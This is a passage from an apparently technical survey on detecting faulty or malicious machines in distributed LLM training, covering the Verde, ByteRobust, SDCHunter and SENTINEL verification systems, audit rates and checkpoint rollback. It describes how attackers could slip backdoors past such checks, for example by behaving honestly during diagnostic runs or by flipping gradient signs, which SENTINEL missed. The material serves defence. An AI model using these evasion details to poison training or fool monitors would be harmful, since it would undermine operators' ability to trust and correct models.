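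5. The referee repeats the first operation whose results differ and rejects the machine that got it wrong.

With $N$ checkpoints at each level, the machines repeat a fraction

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

of the run, which is about 5 percent for $N = 20$. The referee's own work is about a hundredth of what running the model would take. The result is correct as long as one machine is honest, so Verde needs no majority. This suits a company with two sites, where no robust aggregation rule can identify the bad one.

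However, both machines have to do the whole run. If they share a software bug or the same attacker controls both, they may agree on a wrong result without triggering a dispute. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation would remove the need for a second run, but Arun and colleagues estimate that they take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

### Finding the bad machine

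Once engineers know something is wrong, they still have to find the cause among thousands of machines. Standard stress tests miss more than 60 percent of defective GPUs, according to Zheng and colleagues.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that tries the simplest remedies first. If the loss becomes "not a number", it runs the usual GPU and network tests. Then every machine performs one training step on a small reference model with fixed weights and data, and the system removes any machine whose output isn't bit-for-bit correct. If these tests find nothing, it restarts the job, and if the fault returns, it undoes recent code changes.

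As a last resort, ByteRobust replays the training job on groups of machines, using two different groupings. For example, ByteRobust first splits 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, into six groups of four consecutive numbers, and the group 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups them by their remainder after division by 6, and the group 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. In 19 large training jobs, 1.23 percent of failures needed this procedure.

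The method assumes that one machine is faulty and that the fault reappears during the replay. Zheng and colleagues estimate that using this method to find a GPU that makes an error in one replay out of 10,000 would use as much computing as three complete training runs.

ByteDance's own system, SDCHunter, splits the cluster into two halves that train on the same data, and compares hashes of the numbers passing between pipeline stages. During the search, training slows by 3 percent and half the machines duplicate the other half's work. When the hashes differ, engineers remove the affected group, restart training within an hour, and look for the faulty GPU afterward. ByteDance has used SDCHunter in 40 incidents.

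Both systems are designed to detect broken hardware, but an attacker who recognizes a diagnostic run can behave honestly until it ends. Repeating a logged step on another machine avoids this problem because the suspect machine has already sent its result.

### Checking a pipeline without repeating it

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, check the activations (the intermediate results of a stage's layers) and gradients that pipeline stages send each other, without recomputing them. They put trusted verifiers between the stages, and each verifier keeps a running average of what the workers at a stage send:

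$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{h}_t$$

Here $\bar{h}_t$ is the average over that stage's workers at step $t$. The verifier measures how far each worker's message is from $m_{t-1}$ in four ways, including the share of entries with the opposite sign. It flags a worker whose distance is far outside the usual range and bans that worker after five violations, or immediately if the distance is more than 100 times the threshold.

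The main SENTINEL experiments used 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious, to train a 0.6-billion-parameter model. When the attackers sent zeros instead of activations, the final loss rose from 3.82 to 11.76 without SENTINEL and was 3.81 with it. In a separate test on 128 geographically distributed cloud machines, attacks disrupted training only when SENTINEL was not used. On the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, SENTINEL caught 69 percent of the attackers, and the final loss was 0.05 higher than without an attack.

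SENTINEL never detected workers that reversed their gradients or flipped the signs of random entries, and the loss rose to between 3.89 and 3.99. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that undetected attacks did limited damage, and they proved that the harm to convergence shrinks with the detection threshold. But a backdoor doesn't need to harm convergence, and their threat model excludes backdoors.

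The method also needs an honest majority at every stage, honest first and last stages, and about 1,000 attack-free steps at the start. In Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor experiment, each stage had only one machine, so a verifier could not have compared the attacker with an honest worker at the same stage.

### Who checks the checker?

A checksum that a faulty chip computes may itself be wrong. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) distinguishes false alarms caused by rounding from those caused by faults in the verifier. Exact integer arithmetic prevents only those caused by rounding. A false alarm usually leads only to a repeated calculation, as long as the system confirms the fault elsewhere before it removes a machine.

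Checks that run on the suspected server work against faults but not attackers, because a compromised server can skip a check and report that everything matched. Likewise, a receiving site has to hash the update it received instead of trusting a hash from the sender.

The syncer also needs an outside check, and its work is much easier to audit than a site's. Apart from the lengths of the updates, the merge treats each parameter separately. After the syncer has committed to its result, another machine could pick 1 percent of the parameters at random, get those entries directly from the learners, and repeat the merge for them. By the audit formula, this would catch a change to 300 parameters with 95 percent probability, and it would almost certainly catch a backdoor spread over millions. The audit would add about 1 percent to the traffic. The published description of Decoupled DiLoCo includes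 no such audit.

### Going back to a clean checkpoint

If a bad update has already entered the weights, engineers have to return to a checkpoint from before it. The checkpoint must include the optimizer state and the outer momentum, because their current values can also hold part of the error.

ByteRobust saves a checkpoint at every step, keeps copies in the memory of other machines, and slows training by less than 0.9 percent. This works well for faults that engineers notice immediately, but they need older checkpoints for faults they discover later. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a GPU with a visible error rate of 0.01 percent could run for about 10,000 steps before anyone noticed, and spoil ten or more saved checkpoints.

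Audits have the same delay. If operators audit 1 percent of updates, an attacker who corrupts every update from one site gets about 100 accepted on average before an audit catches one, and has a 5 percent chance of getting 300 accepted. Operators should therefore keep checkpoints that go back well beyond 300 rounds, along with the logs needed to recompute each update. When an audit finds a corrupted update, they can recompute that site's earlier updates in parallel to find the first bad one, and restart from the checkpoint before it. Keeping only the latest few checkpoints would save storage, but all of them might contain the backdoor.
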